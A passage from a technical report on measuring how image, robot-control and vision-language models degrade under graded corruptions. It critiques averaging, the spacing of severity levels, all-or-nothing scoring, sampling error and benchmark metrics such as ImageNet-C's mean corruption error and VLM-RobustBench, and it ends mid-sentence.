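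Averaging has misled researchers before. In 2000, Heathcote and colleagues found that an exponential curve describes how individuals' skills improve with practice better than the power law psychologists had long accepted. They blamed the earlier belief on averaged data. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* describes five people whose error rates rise equally steeply as problems get harder, and calls simple averaging "clearly a wrong strategy" in cases like this.

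A tester could instead average the positions of the curves, not their heights. The textbook chapter describes a version of this for response times, called Vincent averaging, which averages quantiles across people (the times below which 10%, 30%, 50% and so on of each person's responses fall). For the five perturbation types in the table, a tester could align the curves at their largest drops before averaging them. The average would keep the 50-point cliff, and the tester could report separately that the cliff occurs anywhere from level 1 to level 5.

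Looking at each curve individually avoids the distortion that averaging can cause, but each curve then rests on less data and is noisier. Estes and Maddox (2005) weigh these two risks in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*. Splitting the inputs into a few meaningful groups is often a good compromise. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tests 23 models on questions about damaged videos, groups the questions by level of reasoning. When something on the glass in front of the camera blocked part of the view, accuracy fell by 27.1 points on basic judgements but only 14.0 points on the third level. Accuracy on undamaged videos was already lower at the third level and had less room to fall, so the smaller drop doesn't mean the models are sturdier on harder questions.

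### Two kinds of damage at once

Most tests apply one perturbation at a time, but a camera can be out of focus and in the dark at once. These invented accuracies (%) are for a model tested at every combination of three levels of defocus and three of darkness.

| | No blur | Some blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90 | 90 | 88 |
| Dusk | 90 | 85 | 60 |
| Night | 88 | 60 | 20 |

Heavy blur alone lowers accuracy by two points, and so does night alone. Adding the two losses would predict 86% for heavy blur at night, but the model scores 20%. The row averages of 89%, 78% and 56% show that darkness matters, but they hide that 20% score. If blur and darkness increase together, accuracy goes from 90% to 85% to 20%, with a 65-point drop in the last step.

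NRTK's guidance warns that the effects of several parameters may not simply add up. Robot experiments give good evidence that this happens. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions, under six kinds of change and every pair of them, with 2,000 trials for each. The model completed 57.3% of tasks when the camera moved, 85.75% when the background changed, and 37.7% when both happened.

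If the camera and background changes were independent, multiplying their success rates would predict 49% success when they were combined. Actual success was below the predicted rate for all 15 pairs of changes, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. In the worst case, where no task failed under both the camera and background changes separately, 43% of tasks would still succeed under each change alone. The combined success rate was lower than that, so if the trials were comparable, at least 5% of tasks must have failed only because the two changes were combined.

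Success rates alone can't show which tasks those were. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, therefore tested six robot-control models on the same 400 task setups under each of six perturbations and under all six at once. The perturbations affected the camera, lighting, image quality, starting position, movement accuracy and instruction wording. They looked for setups where a model succeeded under every perturbation alone but failed under the combination, and setups where it failed under at least one alone but succeeded under the combination.

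These two kinds of change affect the success rate in opposite directions and can cancel out. In one case, the net difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though 29.0% of setups had changed. The highest share of changed setups was 34.5%. For VLA-JEPA under mild perturbations, 75% of the failures under the combination were on setups that the model had handled under each perturbation alone, so testing the perturbations separately would not have revealed them.

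Some of the surprising successes could be luck, because a partly random model has six chances to fail one of the single tests. Sawada and Kasahara reran the models that act partly at random, and the rates of both kinds of change moved by only a few points. But luck would also produce similar rates each time. To rule it out, a tester would have to check whether the same setups change on every run.

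Image classifiers show a similar pattern, but the evidence is less detailed. According to *A Modular System for Enhanced Robustness of Multimedia Understanding Networks* (2024), classifiers trained with altered images lost about 10% of accuracy when the test mixed several kinds of damage instead of using one. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined random (Gaussian) noise with adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to fool a classifier. The patches fooled ResNet-18, a small image classifier, 46% of the time on their own and 78% with the noise. Adding noise had much less effect on transformer classifiers.

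Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, used six kinds of image damage, including blur, rotation and inverted colours. Because order matters, there are 1,950 ways to apply between two and six of them, and they tested 160. They trained networks on each kind of damage alone and tested them on the combinations. How similarly a network represented an image across the single kinds of damage didn't predict how well it handled combinations. Networks with separate modules for undoing each kind of damage handled them better.

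Some studies combine two perturbations without measuring how they interact. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, tested three image classifiers on 69 sets of images, many of which had two kinds of damage. They mainly asked whether training on doubly damaged images makes accuracy more consistent, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the accuracies divided by their mean). This averaged 2.94% after training on clean images, 1.82% after training on one kind of damage and 1.42% after training on two, while average accuracy hardly changed.

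The coefficient of variation ignores the order of the levels, so it is a poor way to detect cliffs. Over levels 0 to 5, it is 26% for the even decline from 90% to 40%. It is 22% for the late cliff in the previous section, with accuracies of 90, 89, 88, 87, 86 and 40%, which makes the model that collapses look more consistent.

### What the weights in an average assume

Average accuracy depends on how often each condition occurs. Averaging all nine cells of the blur and darkness table gives 75%, which is the accuracy to expect if all nine combinations are equally common. If the camera spends 90% of its time in clear daylight and 10% in heavily blurred night, the expected accuracy is 83%. If it splits its time equally between those two conditions, the expected accuracy is 55%. Cameras often use longer exposures in the dark, which causes blur, so a real camera could encounter dark, heavily blurred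 scenes more often than a tester would expect if they assumed blur and darkness were unrelated.

GRAPE-Bench reports its average loss in two ways, weighting either its twelve types of damage equally or every question equally. The choice matters because the loss varies so much by type. Averaged over the models, the loss was 20.1 points for blocked glass and 4.4 points for errors in the video data. Neither average describes the loss for a dashboard camera behind a dirty windscreen or a fixed camera with a bad network connection.

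A benchmark can also unintentionally give extra weight to one weakness. If three of its ten perturbation types are kinds of noise, a model that is robust to noise gets credit three times. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) detects this by comparing two identical networks, each trained on images with a different kind of damage. If training on one kind also makes a network robust to the other, the two kinds overlap, and a benchmark that includes both partly counts the same robustness twice.

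Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows how common the conditions are, but the tester should then say so and report the worst condition's score beside the average.

### The spacing of severity levels

Suppose a model's accuracy at noise strength s is exactly

A(s) = 10 + 80 / (1 + e^((s − 0.5)/0.1)).

The curve falls smoothly from 89% without noise to 50% at a noise strength of 0.5, then levels off near 10%. Two testers each measure it at five noise levels.

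| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester: noise strength | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Stepwise drop (points) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 55 |
| Drop per 0.1 of noise | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| Second tester: noise strength | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Stepwise drop (points) | 14 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Drop per 0.1 of noise | 4.0 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 14.9 |

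Both testers tested the same model, but the first finds a cliff at level 5 and the second finds an almost even decline. The first tester's cliff comes from a last step that is four times as wide as the others. The second tester chose levels that each lowered accuracy by about the same amount, so the decline had to look even. That choice also hides the useful fact that noise of up to 0.2 lowers accuracy by only about three points.

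Dividing each drop by the width of its step makes the two tests easier to compare, and the first tester's cliff mostly disappears. But this means assuming that accuracy fell steadily within each step. The first tester's 55-point drop could have happened entirely between 0.40 and 0.41, and only more measurements between 0.4 and 0.8 can show whether it did. When a model seems to collapse at the last level, as in a 2026 language-model study covered later, it helps to check how far apart the last two levels are.

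The gap between clean inputs and level 1 needs the same check. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) includes a classifier that identifies birds by first recognising features such as wing colour. Its accuracy on clean inputs is 78%.

| Accuracy (%) at level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 61 | 53 | 39 | 25 | 18 |
| Gaussian noise | 59 | 50 | 36 | 21 | 8 |
| JPEG compression | 62 | 58 | 54 | 44 | 31 |
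| Fog | 60 | 57 | 51 | 46 | 33 |

For all four types, the largest single drop, 16 to 19 points, is between the clean images and level 1. The model may be very sensitive to slight damage, or level 1 may already be quite severe. Testing weaker damage would distinguish these explanations.

Even a physical scale requires a choice of spacing between levels. Sawada and Kasahara double the strength of their perturbations at each level. If a model loses accuracy in proportion to strength, it will lose twice as much between levels 2 and 3 as between levels 1 and 2, which could look like the start of a collapse. Doubling is sensible if conditions in use also vary by multiples. Otherwise, the horizontal axis should show strength instead of level number.

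Some levels are based on model accuracy rather than physical strength. LIBERO-Plus ran four models on its tasks and sorted the tasks into five levels by how accurate those models were. Accuracy is therefore bound to fall from level 1 to level 5 for those four models, and probably for similar models too. These levels are useful for finding hard tasks, but the shape of the decline depends largely on where the designers set the boundaries between levels.

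### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tasks take several steps, and a mistake in any one of them makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it completes an L-step task correctly with probability p^L. In this example, p falls by two percentage points from each level to the next.

| Reliability of each step (%) | 99 | 97 | 95 | 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
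| Whole task right, 5 steps (%) | 95 | 86 | 77 | 70 |
| Whole task right, 20 steps (%) | 82 | 54 | 36 | 23 |
| Whole task right, 100 steps (%) | 37 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The model's reliability at each step declines evenly. The first two-point drop lowers accuracy on 20-step tasks by 28 points. On 100-step tasks, the same drop eliminates almost all of the model's successes, which would count as a cliff.

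*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this formula to explain why language models sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly as they get bigger. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to models from the GPT-3 family. When only a completely correct answer counted, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers seemed to jump at the largest sizes. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by the number of changes needed to correct them.

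Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the abilities other researchers had described as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, had appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give either full marks or none. They also made image networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a sharp enough scoring rule. Their curves show performance against model size, but the same arithmetic applies when the horizontal axis is perturbation strength.

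Multiple-choice questions can also produce a jump, because a model picks the option it rates as most probable and a small change in probability can flip its answer. If its probability for the right option out of two falls from 55% to 51% to 47%, its score on that question stays at 1, then drops to 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a smoothly changing score looks like a sudden jump when a benchmark reports only whether it passes a threshold. Over many questions, this produces a cliff only if the breaking points cluster, with many questions crossing the threshold at about the same level.

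Several researchers think the argument goes too far. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that people often want completely correct answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. Partial credit can also be misleading. An answer of 1,120 instead of 9,120 has only one wrong digit but is off by 8,000.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. Wei shows that on one task, converting words into phonetic symbols, the curve for a smooth measure of error still bends sharply as models get bigger. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two sets of exam questions. It scored them by accuracy, the probability they gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of those probabilities. All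 three began to improve only after the model's general prediction error fell below a certain value.

I find both sides partly right about different things, and for robustness tests the disagreement matters less than it seems.

A cliff in whole-task accuracy is real for a user who needs the whole task done, because an attempt with most of the steps right still fails. But an engineer who wants to fix the model should know that its reliability at each step fell only slightly, so it is useful to report both scores.

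The formula p^L is also only a guide, because mistakes are rarely independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right on 20-step tasks. It completes none of the tasks if it makes exactly one mistake in each, but 95% of them if all its mistakes fall in the other 5%. Testers should therefore measure whole-task accuracy directly instead of calculating it from the reliability of each step.

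Schaeffer and colleagues also used a measure of suddenness from BIG-Bench that would work for degradation curves. It divides the total change by the size of a typical step, which is the square root of the median squared step. It gives 5 for the even decline from 90% to 40% and 50 for either of the cliff models in the previous section. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects to the cutoff Schaeffer and colleagues applied, because scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% give only 8.5, which is below the cutoff despite a final jump of 70 points. The measure is also undefined when most steps are zero, as they are for every perturbation type in the first table of this section.

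### Chance

A test uses a limited number of questions, so some of each drop is luck. If the same n questions appear at both levels, and b of them go from right to wrong while c go from wrong to right, the drop is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

SE = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n.

If 8% of the answers on a 500-question test change between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1.3 points. If 25 answers go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 4.5, so the test can't show whether accuracy really fell. Changes in both directions are normal. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger damage to images pushed some wrong answers towards the right one while doing more harm to answers that had been right.

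Using the same questions at every level makes the comparison paired and the test much more precise. With a different set of 500 questions at each level and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of a drop would be about 2.5 points, twice as large as with pairing. Pairing keeps differences in question difficulty from affecting the comparison. *Using Confidence Intervals in Within-Subject Designs* (Loftus and Masson, 1994) explains how to calculate confidence intervals for such experiments. Ordinary error bars around each level's accuracy can overlap even when the paired drop is clear.

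*Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of spatial and physical reasoning, shows how to set up a paired test. Every model sees the same images at four noise strengths, with the same questions and answer key. The random noise for each image depends only on its file name, so anyone can recreate the test exactly. Before running any model, the testers checked that the noise was strong enough to matter but weak enough to leave the images readable. Because each image's noise pattern is fixed, the results could partly reflect those particular patterns. Repeating the test with a few other sets of patterns would show how much.

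The largest measured drop tends to overstate the true drop because testers pick it for being large. Suppose the true drop in accuracy is 2 points at each of five steps, and the measured drops have independent errors with a standard error of 1.3 points. The largest measured drop will average about 3.5 points. With twelve perturbation types and five steps each, there are 60 drops, and the largest will average about 5 points even though every true drop is still 2.

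Resampling by question, a form of the bootstrap, shows how much a result depends on which questions were used. The tester draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps each question's results at all levels together. She then recalculates the curve and its largest drop, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. If the largest drop comes at level 3 in 98% of the samples, its position is fairly certain. If its position varies widely between samples, the data don't support a claim about where the cliff is.

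Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias in the size of the largest drop. A simple solution is to use half of the questions to find the step with the largest drop and the other half to measure the drop at that step.

A model that gets one question about a passage, video or task wrong is more likely to get the others about it wrong too, so treating the questions as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Sawada and Kasahara account for this by resampling their 40 tasks instead of the 400 setups, keeping all ten setups of a task together.

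Small tests can also make a model seem to have failed completely. A model that gets one question in 1,000 right has about a 61% chance of getting none right on a 500-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues found that small language models that seemed unable to do arithmetic scored above chance when tested on enough questions.

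## Experiments with graded image corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C so that researchers would test image classifiers on the same corruptions rather than choose favorable ones. It applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to photographs in 1,000 categories. Each type has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

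### Mean corruption error

The benchmark's main score starts from E(s,c), a classifier's error rate under corruption type c at level s. For each type, the tester adds up the five error rates and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = Σ E(s,c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s,c).

The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 results, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

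Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's error on each type of corruption by AlexNet's because some types are much harder than others. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet got 56.5% of photographs wrong when they were brightened and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise, which scatters coloured specks. After the division, a score of 100 on any type means the model did as badly as AlexNet. They point out that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would give a plain average of the error rates.

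A classifier can get a good mean corruption error just by being accurate on clean photographs. They therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each classifier's clean error first:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s,c) − E_clean] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet,clean].

ResNet-50 is a much more accurate classifier than AlexNet. Its mean corruption error is 76.7, much better than AlexNet's 100, but its relative score is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the gains came mostly from better overall accuracy.

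The published figures are detailed enough to work out roughly what happened in percentage points.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error (%) | 43.5 | 23.9 |
| Average error on corrupted photographs (%) | 78.9 | 61.0 |
| Accuracy lost (points) | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| Share of clean accuracy lost (%) | 63 | 49 |
| Mean corruption error | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mean corruption error | 100 | 105.0 |

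Despite its name, the relative score compares absolute drops. ResNet-50 lost about two points more than AlexNet, but its clean accuracy was 20 points higher. Dividing each drop by clean accuracy makes ResNet-50 look more robust, because it lost 49% of its correct answers while AlexNet lost 63%. AlexNet also had little accuracy left to lose. Under impulse noise, for example, it was right only 7.7% of the time on average. The evidence for a decline in robustness therefore depends on which of these two reasonable measures is used.

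The relative score is also sensitive to corruption types that barely affected AlexNet. AlexNet lost only 17 points under JPEG compression, so the formula divides other classifiers' JPEG losses by a small number. SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, lost about 40 points and scored 229 for JPEG. Its overall relative score is 118, but without JPEG it would be about 110.

Some later classifiers improved on both scores. ResNeXt-50's clean error (22.9%) is almost the same as ResNet-50's, but its mean corruption error (68.2) and relative score (88.6) are both lower. Improvement on both scores at a similar clean error is better evidence of a gain in robustness than either score alone.

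Neither score can show whether a classifier degrades gradually, because both add up the errors at the five levels. The steady and cliff models from the first section have the same clean accuracy and the same average accuracy over the five levels, so they would get identical scores, whatever AlexNet's errors were. Reversing the order of the levels wouldn't change the scores. The original tables give one number per corruption type, so readers can't recover the curves from them.

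### Better models that look less robust

A disagreement like the one over ResNet-50 also appears outside ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested classifiers on microscope images of tissue and cells, with nine types of corruption at five severity levels. Its relative score divides the average error on corrupted images by the error on clean images. AlexNet had the highest clean error and the best relative score on both of the paper's datasets.

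On a dataset for detecting cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, AlexNet's error rose from 14.9% on clean images to 26.9% on damaged ones, a ratio of 1.80. The error of MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones, rose from 9.7% to 26.6%. Its ratio of 2.75 was the worst of the ten classifiers tested. MobileNetV2 does degrade more, but for a hospital choosing between the two, it is at least as good on average, because its error was lower on clean images and about the same on damaged ones.

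The plain average error also helped predict performance on images from other hospitals. In Zhang and colleagues' second dataset, which contained cervical cells, the test images came from hospitals that had supplied no training images. Error on those test images had almost no correlation with error on clean images (−0.02), but it had a correlation of 0.45 with error on artificially damaged images.

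A model's relative score can fall even when the model improves on both clean and corrupted images. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. After its first stage of training, one detector, GLEE-Lite, scored 42.6 on clean images and 23.0 on pixelated ones. After the second stage, it scored 55.0 and 28.4. Both scores rose, but the share of the clean score that it kept on pixelated images fell from 54% to 52%.

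Pathak and colleagues also found that most detectors lost little performance until about level 3 of pixelation. Pixelation shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. Each level halves the width and height of the shrunken image, so level 3 keeps one pixel in 64 and level 5 keeps one in 1,024. The decline therefore starts late partly because of how quickly the levels get harsher.

### Training that resembles the test

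Hendrycks and Dietterich told researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, because doing so would make them overestimate a model's robustness. They allowed training on other distortions, which leaves a loophole, since a distortion with a different name can still look like one of the benchmark's corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that training a classifier on altered images (data augmentation) can improve its performance on a corruption it never saw in training, if the alterations resemble that corruption. None of their training images had motion blur, but some were overlaid with a copy shifted sideways, which looks much like blur. Classifiers trained on geometric changes of this kind did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images, while those trained on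 colour changes did no better.

They then measured the effect more generally. They took nine basic image changes and trained a classifier with every possible subset of them, which made 512 training schemes. To measure how close a scheme came to a corruption, they:

1. passed clean and altered images through a separate neural network and recorded how its internal representation changed,
2. averaged that change over many images, for each training alteration and for the corruption,
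3. took the distance from the corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled training alterations.

Schemes that came closer to a corruption generally had lower error on it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it is a simple property that varies a lot between ordinary images.

The third step uses the nearest alteration instead of the average one because a few similar examples are enough to keep error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

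A better mean corruption error can therefore mean that a training method happens to resemble the benchmark. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made new sets of corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals. Training methods designed to improve robustness did significantly worse on the new sets, though some still beat ordinary training. So part of the progress was general and part was specific to the benchmark. To separate the two, testers need some corruptions that look different from anything in training, because neither an average over 15 corruption types nor a complete degradation curve for each type can do so.

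This is harder with recent models, which are trained on enormous collections of web images. Many of those images are already compressed, resized or blurred, so it is hard to tell which kinds of damage are new to a model.

Researchers still use ImageNet-C's methods. In 2026, *VLM-RobustBench* reused many of its corruption types and calculated mean corruption error for models that answer questions about images, with newer models replacing AlexNet as the baseline. Other researchers have recalibrated ImageNet-C's severity levels, as the next section describes. ImageNet-C is now most useful as a common set of damaged images. Its mean corruption error summarizes accuracy on those images reasonably well, but it is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar damage and doesn't show whether accuracy drops abruptly as severity increases.

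### A combined score for answering questions about images

One response to the limits of a single average is to calculate several scores and combine them. Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, did this with six models that answer questions about photographs. They used 3,000 photographs, about 16,000 questions, and 14 corruption types at five levels. For each model and type, they calculated five scores from the error rates E(0) to E(5), where E(0) is the clean error:

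- First-Drop is the rise in error at level 1 as a share of clean error, (E(1) − E(0)) / E(0).
- Range of Error is the gap between the highest and lowest errors, divided by the lowest.
- Error Rate is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the errors.
- Average Error is the mean error over all the levels.
- Average Difference is the mean rise in error over clean error at levels 1 to 5.

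The Visual Robustness Error is the equally weighted average of the five scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower values are better. The table compares three of the models. ViLT is a small model trained for this task, LLaVA-7B is a general model built on a language model, and PNP is assembled from separate parts without training for the task.

| | ViLT | LLaVA-7B | PNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error (%) | 28.7 | 21.7 | 35.2 |
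| First-Drop | 0.053 | 0.151 | 0.644 |
| Range of Error | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.751 |
| Error Rate (points per level) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Average Error (%) | 34.3 | 28.2 | 55.4 |
| Average Difference (points) | 6.6 | 7.8 | 24.3 |
| Combined score | 0.230 | 0.258 | 0.712 |

Excluding PNP, ViLT has the highest average error of the models but the best combined score. Ishmam and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy and robustness are different, and suggest that robustness should come first in safety-critical systems. But someone who followed that advice and chose ViLT over LLaVA-7B would get more wrong answers on clean images and in all 70 tested combinations of corruption type and level.

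Four of the five scores measure how much the error changes and one measures how large it is, so equal weights give change 80% of the total. The scores also overlap. Average Error includes level 0, so it always equals clean error plus five-sixths of Average Difference. All five scores usually rise together when a model gets worse under damage. First-Drop and Range of Error divide by an error that is usually the clean error or close to it, which favours ViLT because its clean error is high.

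Ishmam and colleagues let users change the weights, and they tried giving each score 60% of the weight in turn. The larger LLaVA-13B ranked first when Average Error had the most weight, and ViLT ranked first when any of the other four scores did. The ranking depends mainly on whether the user cares about the number of mistakes or the increase in mistakes, which is easier to decide by looking at the two numbers separately.

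Another problem is that rescaling can change a model's combined score when testers add or remove a different model. Each score becomes (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where the lowest and highest come from all the models and corruption types in the comparison. PNP has by far the highest average errors, which stretches the scale and makes LLaVA-7B's advantage over ViLT on that measure look small. Recalculating without PNP cuts ViLT's lead in the combined score from 0.028 to about 0.012, although neither model's answers have changed.

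PNP's results need checking because its error jumps from 35.2% on clean images to between 57% and 60% at level 1 of every corruption type. Even the mildest brightening adds 22 points to PNP's error but none to ViLT's or LLaVA-7B's. PNP may be that fragile, but the same pattern would appear if the testers had processed clean and corrupted images differently. Running the clean images through the corruption software at zero strength would show which explanation is correct.

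The Error Rate barely reflects this jump. PNP's slope is 4.0 points per level, not far above the 3.4 of VLE, another model in the test, even though PNP's average rise in error is more than twice VLE's. The slopes are close because a fitted slope gives the first and last steps the least weight.

None of the five scores reveals the clearest difference in shape between ViLT and LLaVA-7B, which is in their errors (%) as contrast changes.

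| Contrast level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.8 | 31.7 | 40.7 | 56.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | 21.7 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 24.9 | 31.5 | 39.7 |

ViLT has the best combined score, but it loses 16 of its 28 points in the last step, which is a cliff by this report's definition. LLaVA-7B loses 8 of its 18, just short of a cliff.

### When stronger damage does less harm

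The scores so far are based on the assumption that a higher level means a harder test. *VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026) tested that assumption on 11 models that read images and text. It applies 42 types of image change at low, medium and high severity, plus seven that are either on or off, such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparisons cover nine models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level reasoning.

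High-severity darkening lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 1.6 points on average, while low-severity glass blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 points. (Another table in the study gives a 4.0-point loss from darkening for the three Qwen models alone, so the 1.6-point figure may be too low.) The study calls this a severity paradox, but the severity labels for darkening and glass blur belong to two unrelated scales, so there is no particular reason to expect "high" darkening to be harder than "low" glass blur.

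The results within each type are more informative. These are the average losses of the three Qwen models on MMBench, in points.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the image) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Glass blur does less harm as it gets stronger, including to the InternVL models, whose losses shrink from 9.8 points to 7.1. The way the blur is made may explain this. Software usually creates it by shuffling nearby pixels and smoothing the picture, and the benchmark lists only the amount of smoothing as changing with severity. Heavier smoothing could hide the jagged edges that shuffling creates, so the higher levels may look blurrier to a person but contain less of what confuses the models.

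Under elastic stretching, performance falls faster as strength increases, but much less suddenly than it appears to when the drop is measured per level. The last step accounts for 19 of the 25 points lost, but it is also the widest, because the strength settings are 30, 80 and 180. Per 10 units of strength, the losses over the three steps are 0.3, 1.0 and 1.9 points.

The study measured how often severity fails to predict difficulty by counting violations, which are cases where a model's performance dropped more at low severity than at medium, or more at medium than at high. It also calculated the rank correlation between severity and the performance drop, which is 1 when the drop always increases with severity.

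| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a violation (%) | 30.2 | 56.1 |
| Average rank correlation | 0.71 | 0.34 |

If the three losses were in random order, with no ties, 83% of cases would have a violation and the average correlation would be zero. Severity therefore predicts loss fairly well on MMBench and poorly on MMMU-Pro.

### Fixed seeds and sampling error

Chance could explain some of these violations, which would weaken the case that severity levels don't work for reasoning questions. The random parts of each corruption come from a fixed seed, so every model sees the same corrupted images. *VLM-RobustBench* argues from this that the violations reflect how the models really behave rather than sampling variance.

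This confuses randomness in the pictures with randomness in the choice of questions. A fixed seed means that anyone who repeats the test will get the same pictures, but the 532 and 869 questions are still random samples of about a fifth of each full set, and another fifth would give different losses.

The study reports how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which is enough to estimate the uncertainty with the paired formula from the previous section. At low severity, the standard error of a loss is about 0.6 points on MMBench and 0.9 points on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro figure is probably too small. Individual models' reported losses on that benchmark are multiples of about 0.31 points, or one question in 324, so the testers seem to have scored only 324 of the 532 questions. That would raise the standard error to 1.1 points.

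The real effects on MMMU-Pro are smaller than this, with average losses of 0.4 points at low severity, 0.9 at medium and 1.7 at high. Suppose the true losses always matched these averages and 4% of answers changed at each step, about the share that changed between clean images and low severity. With 324 questions, chance alone would then produce a violation in roughly 40% to 50% of cases. The observed rate of 56.1% is not much higher, so most of the violations on MMMU-Pro could be noise.

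The reversal for glass blur is more convincing. It is several points in some models. For example, Gemma-3-12B lost 10.7 points on MMBench at low severity and 5.5 at high severity. On average, the reversal appears in both sets of questions. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions about the same pictures.

### Scores for the worst settings

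An average over 133 settings would hide the few that do serious damage, so the study adds four scores:

- the worst-case drop, which is the largest loss in any of the 133 settings
- the severe-failure rate, which is the share of settings where a model loses more than 10% of its clean accuracy
- the largest loss at low severity
- the share of the 42 low-severity settings that cost at most one point.

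On MMBench, heavy upsampling was every model's worst setting, lowering scores by 26 to 34 points. This matters far more to an engineer whose software resizes images than an average loss of a few points. The two low-severity scores work well for detecting early damage. InternVL3.5-4B lost at most one point in 64% of the mild settings, but 10.8 points in the worst of them.

"Worst-case" here means the worst item on a fixed list, so an attacker who searched for worse ones could do more damage. The largest of 133 measured losses also tends to overestimate the true loss. This matters little for a 30-point loss on MMBench, but it matters more on MMMU-Pro, where the worst drops for two models were only 5.6 points.

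The severe-failure rate is harder to compare between the two question sets, because its threshold depends on clean accuracy. Gemma-3-12B has a clean accuracy of 85.3% on MMBench, so a severe failure there means losing more than 8.5 points. On MMMU-Pro its clean accuracy is 33.0%, so losing 3.3 points, or about 11 questions, is enough. Its severe-failure rate is 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro, even though its worst drop is larger on MMBench (32.1 points, compared with 9.9 on MMMU-Pro).

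Some of the largest losses may also be inflated because correct answers were marked wrong. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. The test kept the original answer key, but inverting colours can change the right answer to a question about colour, and mirroring a picture can do the same for a question about left and right. Ishmam and colleagues left greyscale images out of their results because of this problem. Checking which questions still have the same answer would show how much of the loss comes from actual errors.

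### Dividing by the benefit of seeing the image

Models can answer some questions about an image without being given the image. The nine models lost an average of 46.7 points on MMBench when the testers removed the images, but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro. A model may therefore lose little under blur on MMMU-Pro because it hardly used the images in the first place, rather than because it handles blur well.

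*VLM-RobustBench* corrects for this by dividing each loss by the benefit of seeing the image, which it calls visual gain:

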